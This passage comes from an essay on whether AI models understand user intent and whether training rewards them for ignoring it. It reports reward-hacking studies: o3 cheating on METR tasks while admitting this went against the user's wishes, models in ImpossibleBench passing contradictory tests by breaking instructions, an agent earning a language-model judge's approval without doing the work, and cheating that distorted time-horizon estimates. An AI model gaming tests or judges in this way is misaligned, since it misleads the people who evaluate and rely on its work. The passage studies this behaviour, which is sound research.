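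In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Chenyang Yang and co-authors tried to measure how often models fill in such gaps. They found that models met 41.1 per cent of the requirements that prompts left out. Prompts with missing requirements were also about twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Stating every requirement didn't reliably solve the problem, because models have trouble following many instructions at once and some requirements conflict. The study covered mundane requirements about what a good answer should contain, so it doesn't show how often a model would overlook something as obvious as not starting a war.

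Developers can also use written limits in training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and training rewards the preferred one. This is quite close to what Loosemore and Kruel said was possible, since it uses a system's understanding of ethical language to shape what it does. JDP says constitutional AI first made him doubt that early general AIs would be paperclip maximisers.

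But the reward here is the judge's verdict, which can be wrong. JDP warned that careless reinforcement learning against a language-model judge gives bad results. In one of his own projects, an agent learned to win the judge's approval without doing the work. He noticed that such behaviour often starts as a meaningless verbal habit that happens to earn reward, and only later becomes a deliberate strategy.

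In programming and mathematics, the reward often comes from an automatic test instead, which, like the clip count, can reward a result that nobody wanted. A model can therefore finish pretraining with a good idea of what users mean, and then receive rewards that sometimes favour ignoring it.

### Models that can say what the user wanted

In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems do long tasks, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that several models had raised their scores without doing the work the testers intended. METR then asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, ten times whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way did little to stop the cheating.

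METR found that o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at a broader set of mostly software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see how the research tasks would be scored, so it could aim for a high score instead of what the user wanted. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, including difficulty, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

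A model's answer afterwards also doesn't prove that it had the user's intentions in mind while it was cheating, because the question itself suggests that something was wrong. But the answers do rule out the simplest explanation, that o3, like the Roomba, was unable to tell what it did from what the user intended.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong and co-authors, sets up a more direct conflict. It alters the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions, and a model can pass only by violating those instructions. On one version, GPT-5, a leading model, passed 76 per cent of the time. The wording of the prompt affected how often models did this, so the result doesn't show a fixed preference for passing tests over following instructions.

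By June 2026, cheating by models had made METR's main measurement hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

The range is so wide partly because of how the estimate works. METR fits a curve to the results, roughly of the form

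chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.7, an invented figure, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete about 44 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete about 88 per cent. A different verdict on fewer than half of the longest attempts could therefore multiply the horizon by 24. METR considers estimates above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the higher figure isn't a good guide to what the model can do. It does show that the cheating was far from a rare accident.

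### Which results would count against each side

Loosemore and Kruel can claim that they were right about understanding. Language models learned a great deal about what people mean without anyone writing it down, and they usually behave accordingly. Even o3 showed no sign of cheating in more than 99 per cent of its attempts at METR's broader set of tasks. This counts against Bensinger's view that human values were an all-or-nothing target and that a half-good system would be about as likely to get worse as to get better. Many current systems respect most limits most of the time, and developers have found ways to improve them.

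The evidence goes against Loosemore's further claim that a system which knowingly ignored its users' intentions would be too incoherent to become capable. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to distort METR's measurements, yet it was capable enough to launch a rocket in Factorio. None of these models is superintelligent, but Loosemore argued that the fault would stop a machine before it reached that level, so he needs some sign that it is holding today's models back. He also expected his swarm systems to be safe, and language models are more like those than the logical machines he criticised, because they store information across many simple elements.

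Kruel's trend would gain support if more capable models cheated less, even on tasks where cheating was rewarded and nobody was checking. It would lose support if they cheated more while still describing the intended task correctly. METR's two reports offer slight evidence of the second outcome, but they cover different models and use different measures, so they don't establish a trend.

The asymmetry could be tested by training a capable model on clip count alone, in simulated factories where breaking an unstated limit produced more clips and nobody could find out. If Bensinger and Armstrong are right, the model would learn to break the limit, even if it could still explain why the owner would object. The most damaging result for the asymmetry would be a model that kept to the limit through long training, because what it had learned from human text would then be a much stronger protection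 than they supposed. The designers would need to vary how many extra clips the violation produced, since a model might easily pass up a tiny gain.

Andon Labs' vending machines come fairly close to this experiment, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most there without lying. But Andon Labs tests models that others have already trained. Astra's developer had trained it to do much more than increase a bank balance, so we can't tell from the result whether its honesty came from greater ability, as Kruel's trend would suggest, or from deliberate training not to lie.
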